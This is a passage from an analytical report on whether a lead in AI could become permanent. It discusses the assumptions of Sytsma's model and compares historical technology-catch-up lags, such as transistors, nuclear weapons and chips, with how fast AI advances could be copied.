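The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that developers keep it under control, and that only two blocs compete, without allies or explicit trade in goods. It holds feedback strengths fixed, but Sytsma notes that the gap would eventually stop growing if followers caught up faster when they were further behind. A decisive advantage remained possible in a version he worked out where AI replaces labour less perfectly. The study shows how a lead could become permanent, but offers little evidence on how likely that is.

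### Which historical lags are fair references

No historical lag is a fair reference for AI as a whole, but several are useful for particular parts of it.

| Part of AI | Nearest historical lag | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| First copy of a publicly demonstrated method | British transistor, about 8 months | Copying software needs no new materials |
| Finding a secret method, with compute available | Soviet hydrogen bomb, 3 years | AI rarely depends on one idea |
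| Making advanced chips at home | Chinese 7-nanometre chips, 3 to 5 years; lithography machines, 20 years or more | Very little, since AI uses these chips |
| Skills that engineers can practise only on scarce equipment | Chinese stealth-fighter engine, about 25 years | Training runs give results much sooner |
| Running stolen weights or distilling a model on sale | None | No earlier technology was so easy to copy |

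The chip lags are the best guide to AI because chips are an input to it. The engine lag is the weakest guide, and mainly shows how long catching up could take if practical skill became the bottleneck.

The Soviet Union's four-year lag in building an atomic bomb is a fair comparison only for an AI rival that has stolen the methods but must build its own plant before it can use them. A rival that can rent chips or steal a model's weights doesn't have to wait for a plant.
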